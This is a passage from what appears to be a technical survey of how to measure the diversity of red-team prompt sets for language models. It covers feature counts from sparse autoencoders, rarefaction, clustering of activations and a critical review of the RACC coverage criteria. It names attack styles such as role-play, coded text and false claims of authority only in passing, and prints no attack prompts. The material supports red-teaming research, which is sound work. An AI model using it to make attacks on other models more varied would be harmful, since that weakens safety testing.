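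The greedy rule leads clearly at two of the six sizes and is slightly behind at the other four. On the most lenient version of the score, it leads at four of the six, but scores below choosing the longest instructions with 5,000 Alpaca examples and below selecting by tags with 1,000 WizardLM examples. Differences of two or three points may be noise. Elsewhere the paper gives 24.2 instead of 26.8 for what appears to be the same greedy selection of 1,000 Alpaca examples, which would halve the lead there.

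The result was much stronger on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of answers. The model trained on 5,000 greedily chosen WizardLM examples won 19.6% of comparisons, and the best rival won 5.9%. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 22.8% and 9.6%. But this comparison left out the longest-instruction method. The greedy rule also starts from the longest instructions, so some of the gain may come from instruction length.

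The study gives some support to using features as units for measuring variety, but it doesn't test whether they need to come from the target model, which is another reason for caution in applying it to red-teaming. The features came from Llama 3.1 8B, while the model trained on the data was Llama 2 13B. When Yang and colleagues instead took the features from a public dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, the results were similar, slightly worse with 1,000 examples and mostly slightly better with 3,000.

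### Correcting for set size

Adding prompts to a set can raise its feature count but never lower it, so comparing a set of 1,000 prompts with a set of 300 requires a correction for size. Ecologists have the same problem when one survey collects more animals than another. They use rarefaction, which estimates how many species the larger survey would have found if it had collected only as many animals as the smaller one. *Formal Disco* (2026) used this method to compare differently sized collections of computer programs.

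For a prompt set, let N be the number of prompts, S the feature count, and nᵢ the number of prompts that activate feature i. The expected feature count in a random draw of m prompts is

$$E[S_m] = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[ 1 - \binom{N-n_i}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m} \right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the draw misses feature i, which happens when all m prompts come from the N − nᵢ that don't activate it. One minus that is the probability that the feature appears, and adding these up over all features gives the expected count. For two prompts drawn from the four in the example, there are six possible pairs:

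| Feature | Prompts that activate it | Probability of appearing in a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5/6 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 1 each | 1/2 each |

The total for two prompts is 5.17 features. The same calculation gives 3.5 for one prompt, 6.25 for three and 7 for all four. To compare this set with a set of two prompts, the team would use 5.17, not 7.

The whole curve is more informative than any one point on it. It starts at the average number of features per prompt. It would stay flat if all the prompts activated the same features, and rise in a straight line if they shared none. Dividing the end by the start gives 7/3.5 = 2.0, on a scale from 1 for four prompts that activate the same features to 4 for four that share none. The last step of the curve equals the number of features that only one prompt activates, divided by N, which here is 3/4.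 This roughly estimates how many new features another prompt of the same kind would add.

A rarefaction curve that levels off shows only that more prompts of the same kind would add few new features, not that the set has reached every feature it could. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), a study of spelling that applies rarefaction to word lists, notes that the curve must end at the observed count, because a draw of the whole set contains everything in it.

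The other mistake is to take the first m prompts in the file instead of drawing m at random. In the spelling study, the number of distinct syllables in the first 20,000 words in alphabetical order was 25 standard deviations below the formula's prediction. Red-team prompts are often grouped by theme in a file, so the first few hundred could likewise activate fewer distinct features than the formula predicts.

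### Correcting for length

Equal numbers of prompts can still contain very different numbers of tokens. A team can compare only prompts of similar length, as Tava did with embedding distances, but it may then have to discard much of its data. Another way is to rarefy the tokens as well:

1. Run every prompt through the target model in full.
2. Choose the same number of token positions at random from each prompt, for example 20.
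3. Count the features active on those positions only.
4. Repeat many times and average the counts.

This stops a 500-token prompt from having 25 times as many chances to activate a feature as a 20-token one, but it doesn't fully correct for length. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) measured word variety in samples with a common number of tokens. This greatly weakened the effect of text length, but some of it remained, and its form depended on the number chosen. The same is likely for features, because a token late in a long prompt has more text before it. Sun and colleagues found features throughout Gemma 2 2B that track distance from the start of the text, so long prompts can activate features that short ones never do.

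Some of the length effect reflects real variety. A prompt that combines a role-play, a coded request and a false claim of authority will be longer than one that uses a single trick, and it contains more ideas. A length correction removes some of that variety along with the padding, so both the corrected and uncorrected figures are worth reporting. If one prompt set leads only before the correction, length may explain its lead.

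### How often each feature occurs

A feature adds one to the count whether it appears in one prompt or 900. Suppose each of 100 prompts activates a single feature. Feature 1 is active in 94 of them, and features 2 to 7 are active in one each. The count is 7, even though nearly all the prompts share one idea. It would also be 7 if the prompts were split almost evenly among the seven features.

An effective number takes into account how often each feature is activated. It uses the Vendi score's formula but replaces the eigenvalues with each feature's share of all the activations in the set, counting a feature once for every prompt that activates it. The effective number for the 100 prompts is 1.4. The four-prompt example has 14 activations, and its seven features have shares of 4/14, 3/14, 2/14, 2/14, 1/14, 1/14 and 1/14, which give an effective number of 6.1.

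The effective number of features can be much smaller than a bare count. Wang, Yang and colleagues computed it from the size of the coefficients instead of the number of prompts. For an ordinary token-level dictionary, it was below 7% of the number of live features in their sample, meaning that a small minority of features accounted for most of the activation, which a bare count would not show.

The effective number reflects how evenly a set uses its features, not how much its prompts differ from each other. A hundred copies of prompt D have an effective number of 6, the same as one copy, because each copy activates the same six features equally often. The rarefaction curve for the copies is flat, which shows the repetition, so the two measures work best together.

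### Features that are almost always active

Some features are active so often that they can't distinguish one prompt from another. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found several that are active on more than 90% of all tokens. Even a feature active on only 10% of tokens would appear in 96% of 30-token prompts, if its activations were independent across tokens.

Dense features add about the same amount to every count, so they rarely change which of two prompt sets scores higher. They distort an effective number of features more, because they make up a large share of the activations. Sun and colleagues also found that dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one for each end of a single scale, so a prompt set that activates both features in a pair counts one property twice.

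Dense features appear to represent something real, so deleting them as errors may not be safe. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the activations that dense features describe and trained a new dictionary on the rest, few dense features appeared. Some dense features in the middle layers seemed to track the current topic of the text, so the same feature could stand for casinos in one passage and health care in another. Two prompts on different subjects could then activate the same feature, and the count would miss the difference. A red team can reasonably leave dense features out of the count, but they may still hold information about the prompts.

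### Features for punctuation and single words

If features mostly responded to particular words, counting features would be little better than counting words. How common such features are depends on the definition. Cho and colleagues required one word to dominate a feature's strongest responses, and fewer than 2% of features qualified in each model they examined. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) used a much looser test and found that 76% of features responded to at least one token presented on its own. A feature can pass that test and still respond to context.

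Two other studies looked at what the features mean. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that looked like signs of reasoning. In 30% to 78% of them, depending on the model, layer and data, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the activation. Wang, Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from a token-level dictionary and found that only 17.2% represented a stable concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern couldn't explain. The figure was 34.8% for their dictionary trained on averages over spans.

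Much of an ordinary feature count may therefore reflect vocabulary and formatting. Rewriting a prompt with synonyms could raise the count by activating features for the new words, a weakness it shares with distinct-n. To address this, *AuditBench* uses a language model to discard features whose descriptions are low-level or syntactic. The filter depends on accurate descriptions, and for red-teaming it may also remove too much, since some attacks work through odd spelling, code or unusual punctuation. The counts with and without the filter measure different things, and a large gap between them would suggest that the variety is mainly in the wording.

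### Features that miss what they should detect

A feature's description usually comes from texts that activate it, so it doesn't show how often the feature fails to activate on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these failures in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activate it and had a language model write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

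Most features responded well to the new passages, but some with clear meanings did not. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, the study found 1,347 with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. The quality of the passages does not explain these failures. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

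Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of one million. The true figures may be lower, because the study left out rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the largest dictionaries. A larger dictionary may capture finer distinctions, but on this evidence its features are less reliable.

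Misses can make a feature count too low or too high. The count is too low if a feature for requests about weapons fails to activate on the only such prompt in the set. It can be too high when a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. Tian and colleagues give the example of a general math feature that doesn't activate when an algebra feature does. Two math prompts might then activate no features in common, although the target model represents what they share.

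Large prompt sets partly compensate for features that sometimes fail to activate when they should. If a feature activates on half of the prompts it should, and its misses are independent, five such prompts have a 97% chance of activating it at least once, compared with 50% for one prompt. The count is therefore least reliable for ideas that appear in only one prompt, and a diverse prompt set contains many of those.

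## Grouping activations into clusters or directions without a dictionary

A feature count requires a dictionary trained for the target model, and any flaws in that dictionary's features affect the count. A red team can avoid both problems by taking one activation per prompt, grouping similar activations and counting how many groups the prompts fall into.

### From activations to groups

The usual procedure has four steps:

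1. Run each prompt through the target model and keep one activation, such as the one at the last position before the reply begins.
2. Shorten it from thousands of numbers to a few dozen with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The coefficients along the first few directions stand in for the whole activation.
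3. Group the shortened vectors, usually with K-means. This method starts with K centers, assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. Count the groups that contain at least one prompt from the set, and divide by K.

If K is 4 and all the prompts in a set fall into two of the groups, the set's coverage is 50%.

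Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) used the first three steps in *AcTracer* to estimate a model's benchmark score while marking only some of its answers. They grouped the questions by activation and sampled from every group. This works best when the model performs similarly on all the questions in a group, so their experiments offer some guidance on how to form the groups.

**Layer.** The error in the paper's estimates was 22% larger on average when they were made from the last layer instead of a middle one. The last-layer figures for one model, Phi-4, are identical to those from a different experiment in the paper, which is probably a copying mistake, but excluding Phi-4 only changes the average to 24%. A middle layer is a sensible default, though the last layer did better in 6 of the remaining 24 comparisons.

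Activations from one model have a large part in common, whatever the prompt. Subtracting the average activation, called centering, removes it. Centering doesn't change the distance between any two activations, but it changes the directions PCA finds. Without centering, the first direction mostly points toward the average, and every prompt has a large coefficient along it. A team comparing two prompt sets should subtract the same average from both. Subtracting each set's own average would center both sets on zero, even if one were entirely about fraud and the other entirely about weapons.

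**Number of clusters.** Adding clusters can always reduce the total squared distance from the vectors to their centers, which reaches zero when every prompt has its own cluster. Huang and colleagues therefore plotted this total against the number of clusters, K, and chose the "elbow", after which adding clusters helps much less. When they fixed K at 8 instead, the error in estimating the benchmark score grew by 33% to 128% on average, depending on the model. The best K for estimating a benchmark score may not be the best for measuring diversity, but the result is a reason not to rely on a software default.

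They also used a version of K-means that makes all clusters the same size. A diversity measure should avoid this constraint, because it would spread 90 copies of one prompt over several clusters.

Huang and colleagues fitted the clusters on the same questions they sampled from, which suits their purpose but would make a coverage score useless. K-means gives every cluster at least one member, so a set measured against its own clusters always has 100% coverage, even if its prompts are nearly identical. A red team has to fit the clusters on other prompts or on a pool of all the sets it wants to compare. With pooling, adding another set later changes the clusters and therefore every earlier score.

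### How RACC defines coverage

The most developed method of this kind for red-teaming is RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria), which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first circulated under the title *RACA*. It fits its directions and clusters on 100 harmful calibration prompts, giving priority to prompts that have already succeeded as attacks. PCA reduces each activation to 64 coefficients, and K-means forms 32 clusters from the calibration prompts. RACC repeats these steps at layers 15 to 18 and averages the scores.

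Let h(x) be the activation for prompt x, μ the average over the calibration set, and v₁ to v₆₄ the principal directions. The coefficient of x along direction j is

$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu)$$

Wei and colleagues call these directions safety features. They are not entries in a dictionary, so "direction coverage" is a clearer name for the first score. It is the share of directions along which at least one prompt in the set D has a coefficient above a threshold ε, set at 5:

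$$\text{direction coverage} = \frac{|\{\,j : f_j(x) > \varepsilon \text{ for some } x \in D\,\}|}{64}$$

Pairwise coverage asks which directions occur together. It uses a lower threshold ε′ of 2.5, and 64 directions form 2,016 pairs:

$$\text{pairwise coverage} = \frac{|\{\,(i,j),\ i<j : f_i(x) > \varepsilon' \text{ and } f_j(x) > \varepsilon' \text{ for some } x \in D\,\}|}{2016}$$

For the other two scores, let z(x) be the list of a prompt's 64 coefficients and c₁ to c₃₂ the cluster centers. Cluster coverage is the share of clusters that the set reaches:

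$$\text{cluster coverage} = \frac{|\{\,k : c_k \text{ is the center nearest to } z(x) \text{ for some } x \in D\,\}|}{32}$$

Boundary coverage looks for prompts that fit no cluster well. Wei and colleagues describe it as the share of prompts that are farther than a distance δ, set at 8, from every center:

$$\text{boundary coverage} = \frac{|\{\,x \in D : \min_k \lVert z(x) - c_k \rVert > \delta\,\}|}{|D|}$$

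RACC has two more scores based on single directions. One is the share of directions whose value is among the two largest for at least one prompt. The other divides each direction's range of values into ten intervals and measures the share of intervals that the prompt set reaches.

A small example with three directions shows how the four formulas differ. Prompts A and B have coefficients (6, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Only the first direction passes the threshold of 5, so direction coverage is 1/3. Prompt A combines directions 1 and 2, and B combines 2 and 3, so pairwise coverage is 2/3. If the cluster centers are (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 5) and (−5, 0, 0), A is nearest to the first, at a distance of 3.2, and B is nearest to the second, at 2.2, so cluster coverage is 2/3. With δ set to 3 here, only A is more than δ from every center, so boundary coverage is 1/2. Adding an exact copy of A leaves the first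 three scores unchanged but raises boundary coverage to 2/3.

A share of prompts is therefore a poor measure of variety, but the software probably computes something else. In the main experiments, adding prompts never lowered boundary coverage, whereas a share of prompts should have fallen whenever most of the new prompts were near a center. The values printed to four decimal places are also all multiples of 1/128. Both facts fit a different measure, the share of the 32 clusters that contain at least one distant prompt, averaged over four layers.

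The sign of a coefficient causes another problem. PCA could return either a direction or its opposite, so which end counts as positive is arbitrary. As defined, direction coverage ignores prompts at the negative end, however extreme they are. Using the coefficient's absolute value would include them, but would treat opposite kinds of prompt as the same.

### Adding paraphrases, benign prompts and successful attacks

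Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. The harmful prompts came from two benchmarks, SorryBench (44 categories of harm) and the toxic part of ORBench (ten categories). They started with a random set of harmful prompts and added the same number of new prompts of one of four kinds: ordinary harmful prompts from the same benchmark, paraphrases of prompts already in the set, harmless instructions from Alpaca, or prompts that had drawn a harmful reply.

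The table compares RACC with the average of five scores for individual neurons, using settings from *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024). It gives the average change for the three models, as a percentage of the starting score.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron scores, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron scores, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
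| Ordinary harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Benign prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful attacks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

On average, successful attacks add the most to RACC's scores, followed by ordinary harmful prompts and then benign prompts, which is the intended order. The neuron scores instead rise most for benign prompts, which Wei and colleagues consider a serious failure.

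Whether the increase is a failure depends on what the score is for. Alpaca's instructions cover different subjects from the harmful prompts, so a score meant to measure variety of any kind should rise when they are added. A red team doesn't want harmless prompts to raise its score, but it could remove them before measuring. The large percentage increases also start from small values. One of the five scores is the share of neurons that rank among the most active in their layer for at least one prompt. On ORBench, that share rose by 83%, from about 5% to about 9%.

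Paraphrases are a more useful test, because a diversity score should ignore them whatever its purpose. RACC ignores them fairly well on SorryBench. On ORBench, paraphrases raised the average by more than half as much as new prompts did, and they raised the score based on each prompt's two largest coefficients slightly more than new prompts did (15.36% against 15.19%). On Vicuna with ORBench, paraphrases raised pairwise coverage by 9.37% and new prompts raised it by only 5.51%, although Wei and colleagues say that the pairwise, cluster and boundary scores follow the expected pattern perfectly.

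The layer also affects RACC's sensitivity to paraphrases. In a separate test on Vicuna with SorryBench, paraphrases raised the average score by 5.57% at layer 16 and by 10.46% at layer 17. At layer 17, new prompts raised it by only 7.82%, less than paraphrases did. Averaging over four layers may reduce some of this variation, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that the choice among these layers is unimportant.

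### How stable the results are

The averages make the claim that RACC responds most to successful attacks look stronger than it is. On SorryBench, successful attacks raised direction coverage by 5.01%, and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 5.18%. On Vicuna alone, the increases were 4.59% and 9.51%, respectively. On ORBench, successful attacks raised coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts did, by 8.58% compared with 6.38%.

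Qwen contributes almost nothing to these averages because its direction coverage could hardly rise: it was already 0.99 on SorryBench and 1.00 on ORBench before any prompts were added. This is probably because RACC applies the same threshold of 5 to every model, although coefficient sizes differ between models, as they do for dictionary features. Wei and colleagues propose a variant that sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of coefficient sizes in the calibration set. This should prevent the problem, but they report the variant's results only for Vicuna.

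They also varied the thresholds, the number of clusters and the other settings on Vicuna. Across the 36 combinations of score, setting and benchmark, successful attacks raised coverage less than ordinary harmful prompts in 29, by the same amount in three, and more in four. These results contradict their conclusion that successful attacks consistently add more coverage than the alternatives.

A diversity score need not favor successful attacks, since they could all use the same trick. RACC favors them in the main results, which may be partly because its calibration set prioritizes prompts that have succeeded.

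The variation between runs is a bigger concern. The paper reports the default setup on Vicuna with SorryBench in three comparisons. Benign prompts raised the average score by 0.22% in one, 1.00% in another and 5.01% in the third, while paraphrases raised it by 1.30% to 6.35%. The finding that RACC barely reacts to benign prompts therefore depends partly on the run, and a difference of a few percent between two prompt sets could easily be noise.

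Another result suggests that the centering may not work as intended. When Wei and colleagues recorded only the largest coefficient for each prompt, coverage was 1/64 for every prompt set they tested on Vicuna, including those with benign prompts. This means that at each layer, the same direction had the largest coefficient for every prompt. Centering makes the coefficients along each direction average zero over the calibration prompts, so such a result would be very unlikely if the test prompts resembled the calibration prompts. Either some part common to all prompts remained after centering, or the calibration prompts differ systematically from the test prompts.

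### The size of the calibration set

A calibration set of 100 prompts limits what RACC can measure. With 32 clusters, each center averages the activations of about three prompts, so replacing a few prompts could shift it a lot. After centering, 100 activations can vary along at most 99 directions. Wei and colleagues report results for 128 directions on Vicuna, so they must have used more prompts for that test or included directions along which the calibration set doesn't vary.

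They also tried smaller calibration sets. With ten prompts, successful attacks raised the average score by 0.73% and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 1.71%. With 20 or more, successful attacks raised it more. But ten prompts cannot yield 64 directions or 32 clusters, so those numbers must have changed in the smaller tests too, and the effect of calibration size alone is unclear.

### Harms that the calibration set lacks

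The best evidence that RACC tracks diversity comes from a test in which Wei and colleagues varied the number of harm categories in ORBench prompt sets. Compared with sets drawn from two categories, the average score was 21% higher with five categories and 52% higher with all ten. Cluster coverage was 72% higher with ten categories than with two. The average of the neuron scores hardly changed, at 4% lower with five categories and 1% higher with ten than with two.

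Neuron scores did better in *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), where they reflected the diversity of categories in 30 of 33 combinations of score, model and task. The models in that study were mostly older and smaller, and the tasks were not about safety, so both results may be right.

RACC had an advantage in this test because the calibration and test prompts came from the same benchmark. A red team looking for new kinds of attack cannot calibrate on examples of them. If a harm is absent from the calibration set, it may have no cluster of its own, and its prompts will go to the nearest existing cluster.

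In another experiment, Wei and colleagues divided ORBench's ten categories into five pairs and calibrated RACC on one pair at a time. They then scored sets of 100 prompts, with each set drawn from two categories. The average score was 10% lower when one category was missing from the calibration set than when both were present. When both were missing, the score was 25% lower and cluster coverage was 42% lower. All the sets had the same number of prompts and categories, so RACC scored equally varied prompts lower because the calibration set didn't cover their subjects.

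Wei and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that RACC responds to the harms it was calibrated on. This is useful for checking a prompt set against a known list of harms, but it is a serious flaw for a red team that wants credit for finding something new. RACC probably responds weakly to benign prompts for the same reason, since they are also unlike anything in the calibration set.

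Boundary coverage fell by 43%, slightly more than cluster coverage, even though it is meant to pick out prompts that fit no existing cluster. The published values suggest that the software counts clusters that contain a distant prompt. If so, part of the fall occurred because the prompts reached fewer clusters. PCA may also have contributed, because it keeps only the 64 directions along which the calibration prompts vary most. A new kind of prompt may differ from them mainly along the discarded directions, and its shortened vector would then be close to the average, making the prompt look ordinary.

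Suppose activations have two dimensions and the calibration prompts vary only from left to right, so PCA keeps the horizontal direction and drops the vertical one. A prompt far above all the others can have the same horizontal coefficient as a prompt in the middle, so the score does not distinguish them. A team can detect such cases by measuring the part of each activation that lies outside the retained directions, then reading the prompts for which it is largest.

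### Clusters compared with dictionary features

Fitting clusters or principal directions takes much less compute than training a dictionary. It requires running each calibration prompt through the target model once, whereas Yang and colleagues trained their dictionary on 10 billion tokens. A red team can therefore use clusters or directions on any model whose activations it can read, even if nobody has published a dictionary for it.

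Clustering can also use information that a dictionary loses. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs only part of each activation, while clusters can be fitted on the full activation. RACC loses much of this advantage because it keeps only 64 of the 4,096 directions in a model such as Llama 2 7B. The information it discards is different from what a dictionary loses, but may be just as important.

Prompt length affects clusters less directly than it affects feature counts, because each prompt yields a single vector and can fall into only one cluster, whatever its length. Length can still influence which cluster that is.

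The main disadvantage of clusters is that each prompt belongs to only one. Suppose a prompt set covers three topics, each in four framings. Seven features, three for the topics and four for the framings, could describe all 12 combinations, with each prompt activating two features. K-means would need 12 clusters to keep the combinations apart. With fewer, it would have to merge some, and might group prompts by topic, by framing or by a mixture of both. The team could not tell which from the cluster count.

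Principal directions avoid this restriction, because a prompt can have large coefficients along several of them. But they must be at right angles to each other, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions. The model probably represents far more concepts than that, so a single direction will often mix several concepts. PCA also ranks directions by how much the calibration prompts vary along them, not by how much they affect the target's replies.

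Clusters and directions don't come with labels, so someone has to read the prompts in a cluster, or those with the largest coefficients along a direction, and decide what they have in common. Wei and colleagues did this for five of the first ten directions on Vicuna and named them deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The names fit the examples in the paper, but Wei and colleagues don't discuss the other five directions.

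The examples also show that a prompt can score highly without being a useful attack. In the case study, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage asked how the model protects user data from hackers. It had coefficients above the threshold along 24 directions, so it alone covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs. The question concerns privacy, hacking and security, but any model should answer it.

Rarefaction and effective numbers also work for clusters and require only the number of prompts in each cluster. RACC measures only the share of clusters reached, so a set with nearly all its prompts in one cluster can score the same as a set spread evenly.

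That share also depends heavily on how many clusters the analyst chooses. In the tests on Vicuna with ORBench, the starting prompts reached 94% of the clusters when there were 16, 77% when there were 32 and 62% when there were 64. The percentage fell even though the prompts reached more clusters, from 15 up to about 40.

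## Choosing what to divide the count by

Dividing two feature counts by the same number cannot change which is larger. If one prompt set activates 4,500 features and another activates 5,000, dividing both counts by 10,000 or by a million leaves the second ahead. A team that only wants to rank prompt sets for one target model can compare the counts directly.

The denominator matters when a team claims that a prompt set is nearly complete, because the team has to say what a complete set would activate. It also matters when the team compares results from two target models, because their dictionaries may differ in size. If the total leaves out some features, the team must also leave them out of the count, which can change the ranking.

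### A worked case

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features. Of these, 15,000 are live, 12,000 are active somewhere in a reference corpus, and 600 are relevant to the risk the red team is testing. Prompt sets A and B have 500 prompts each. Set A activates 4,500 features, of which 4,200 are active on the reference corpus and 240 are relevant. Set B activates 5,000 features, of which 3,960 are active on the reference corpus and 210 are relevant.

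| Denominator | Set A | Set B | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary (16,384) | 27.5% | 30.5% | Everything the dictionary lists |
| Live features (15,000) | 30.0% | 33.3% | Features known to activate on some text |
| Features active on the reference corpus (12,000) | 35.0% | 33.0% | Features that this particular text activates |
| Relevant features (600) | 40.0% | 35.0% | Features that someone has linked to the risk |

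B leads on the whole dictionary and on live features, while A leads on the reference corpus and on relevant features. The lead changes because restricting the total to the reference corpus or the relevance list also removes features from each set's count. B activates 1,040 features that are never active on the reference corpus, compared with 300 for A. Dividing B's full 5,000 by 12,000 would give 42% and put B ahead again, but some of those 5,000 features are not among the 12,000, so the result is not a share and could exceed 100% with a larger prompt set.

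The whole dictionary is the easiest total to divide by, because its size is known and the team has nothing to adjust. But dead features limit coverage regardless of the prompts. Even an ideal prompt set would hardly exceed 35% coverage in the largest dictionary from Templeton and colleagues, compared with about 93% in the GPT-4 dictionary from Gao and colleagues.

Dividing by live features removes this limit. But Paulo and colleagues found that the number of live features depends on the text used to look for them, so the team should state how many tokens it ran and where they came from. If a red-team prompt activates a feature that had looked dead, the feature belongs in both the total of live features and the count of activated ones.

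Even when the count is divided by the number of live features, percentages from two target models are only roughly comparable. A dictionary that keeps 100 features per token will usually give a higher count than one that keeps 50, and a large dictionary may have several features where a small one has a single broad feature. A difference between 30% in one model and 20% in another could come from the dictionaries alone.

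Dividing by the number of features that a reference corpus activates supports a narrower claim, that the prompts activate a certain share of those features. Feature Activation Coverage, from Li and colleagues, uses such a corpus. The choice of corpus determines which features count. B's 1,040 extra features might come from odd formatting or from a new kind of attack that nothing in the corpus resembles. Leaving them out would exclude them in either case, so the team should report their number separately and read some of the prompts that activate them.

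Dividing by the number of relevant features comes closest to measuring what a red team wants to know, since most features in a dictionary have little to do with any one risk. But someone has to decide which features are relevant. A leads B by 30 of the 600 relevant features, or 5%, so a modest number of wrong labels could erase the lead.

### How well ten benchmarks cover a dictionary

The most detailed evidence on these choices comes from benchmarks. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) measured which features standard benchmarks activate in five open models. Its main results use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public feature dictionary for layer 19, and ten benchmarks that test factual accuracy, math, reasoning and social bias.

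Their coverage score uses the strength of activation instead of a simple count. For feature c and question i, they first average the feature's coefficient over the question's tokens, so that long questions don't dominate:

$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|} \sum_j \text{SAE}(x_{i,j}, c)$$

Here |xᵢ| is the number of tokens in the question and SAE(xᵢ,ⱼ, c) is the coefficient of feature c on token j. They then add up these averages over all the questions in benchmark b, and divide by the mean of the same sum over all K features in the dictionary:

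$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} \tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{c'} \sum_{i \in b} \tilde{s}_{c',i}}$$

A score of 1 means the benchmark activates this feature as much as its average feature. The suite's score is the mean of the ten benchmarks' scores. The paper counts a feature as missing if that mean is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

Because the denominator is the benchmark's average, a feature's score also depends on the other features. Suppose three features have sums of 6, 3 and 0. The mean is 3, so they score 2, 1 and 0. If new questions raise only the first sum, to 24, the mean becomes 9 and the second feature's score drops from 1 to 0.33. Adding questions can therefore push a feature below the threshold, while a feature count never falls as prompts are added.

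By this measure, the suite missed 314 features, with labels including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Individual benchmarks missed far more, and all but one missed at least 30% of the features.

Bohacek and colleagues report the 314 missing features as 1%, a figure that also depends on the denominator. They appear to use two sizes for the Llama dictionary. They give its size as about 65,536 features, but elsewhere they write that it has 2.8 times as many features as the one for Gemma 2 2B. The full sizes would give a ratio of 4, while 2.8 matches the numbers of features they later judged for relevance, 45,199 and 16,104. The missing features are 0.5% of 65,536 and 0.7% of 45,199, so the difference is harmless here.

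Some of the gaps are real. In SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, features for compilation and computer security were among the least covered, and none of its 12 source projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, a feature for Cuba and one for military conflict almost never occurred together. Bohacek and colleagues searched the questions and found none about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

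Other gaps seem to come from faults in the dictionary or its labels. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the features missing from the same ten benchmarks include one labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though two of the ten consist of math problems. Either the feature fails to activate on much of what its label describes, or the label is too broad. A missing feature is a reason to check whether a subject is absent, but only reading the prompts can confirm it.

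A reference corpus of ordinary conversations might barely include some features that a red team would want credit for activating. When Bohacek and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two models at once and vote for the better reply, one of the least covered features was labeled "The assistant should reject inappropriate or NSFW requests". Adding harmful requests to the reference corpus would help, but only for known harms, as with RACC's calibration set.

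### Judging which features are relevant

To find out how much of a dictionary each benchmark should cover, Bohacek and colleagues gave the feature labels to Gemini 2.5 Flash in groups of 20. For each label and benchmark, Gemini classified whether activating the feature would plausibly help or hurt accuracy. The table gives the share of features it classified as relevant for six of the 12 benchmarks.

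| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 53.1% | 30.7% |
| Vectara (factual accuracy) | 44.3% | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 32.0% | 29.4% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 19.7% | 14.2% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 8.2% | 4.9% |

The share of features labeled relevant runs from 4.9% to 53.1%, so the same number of activated features could be a large part of the relevant features for one benchmark and a small part for another. The share also depends on the dictionary. For Natural Questions, Gemini labeled more than half of the Gemma features relevant but less than a third of the Llama features.

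Bohacek and colleagues conclude that relevance depends more on the benchmark than on the dictionary, because the benchmarks rank in much the same order for both models. However, Natural Questions comes first for Gemma and third for Llama. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge read both lists of labels and probably applied the same idea of relevance to each.

They report their main results for the full dictionary, because selecting features with a filter could introduce bias. However, the full dictionary includes poor and nearly duplicate features. They recommend filtered lists for inspecting results by hand but advise against using them for overall statistics.

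For a red team, that advice may be too strict. A team can learn almost nothing about a particular risk from a percentage of the full dictionary, and it can limit the bias by fixing the list before it measures any prompts. The list should also cover methods of attack. A judge asked only about weapons would probably leave out features for role-play, coded text or false claims of authority, even though those features distinguish one attack on that subject from another. Having a second judge work from the same labels would show how many of the choices are a matter of opinion.

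### Why large prompt sets approach full coverage

A feature counts as covered after a single activation. If each prompt activates a feature with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n prompts activates it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for a common, an uncommon and a rare feature.

| Share of prompts that activate the feature | 50 prompts | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
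|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

With 5,000 prompts, a feature is almost certain to appear even if only one prompt in a thousand activates it. Some of these rare activations will be accidental, such as a weak response to an unrelated word. Two sets of 5,000 prompts with quite different content could therefore both reach nearly full coverage, and the percentage would no longer distinguish them.

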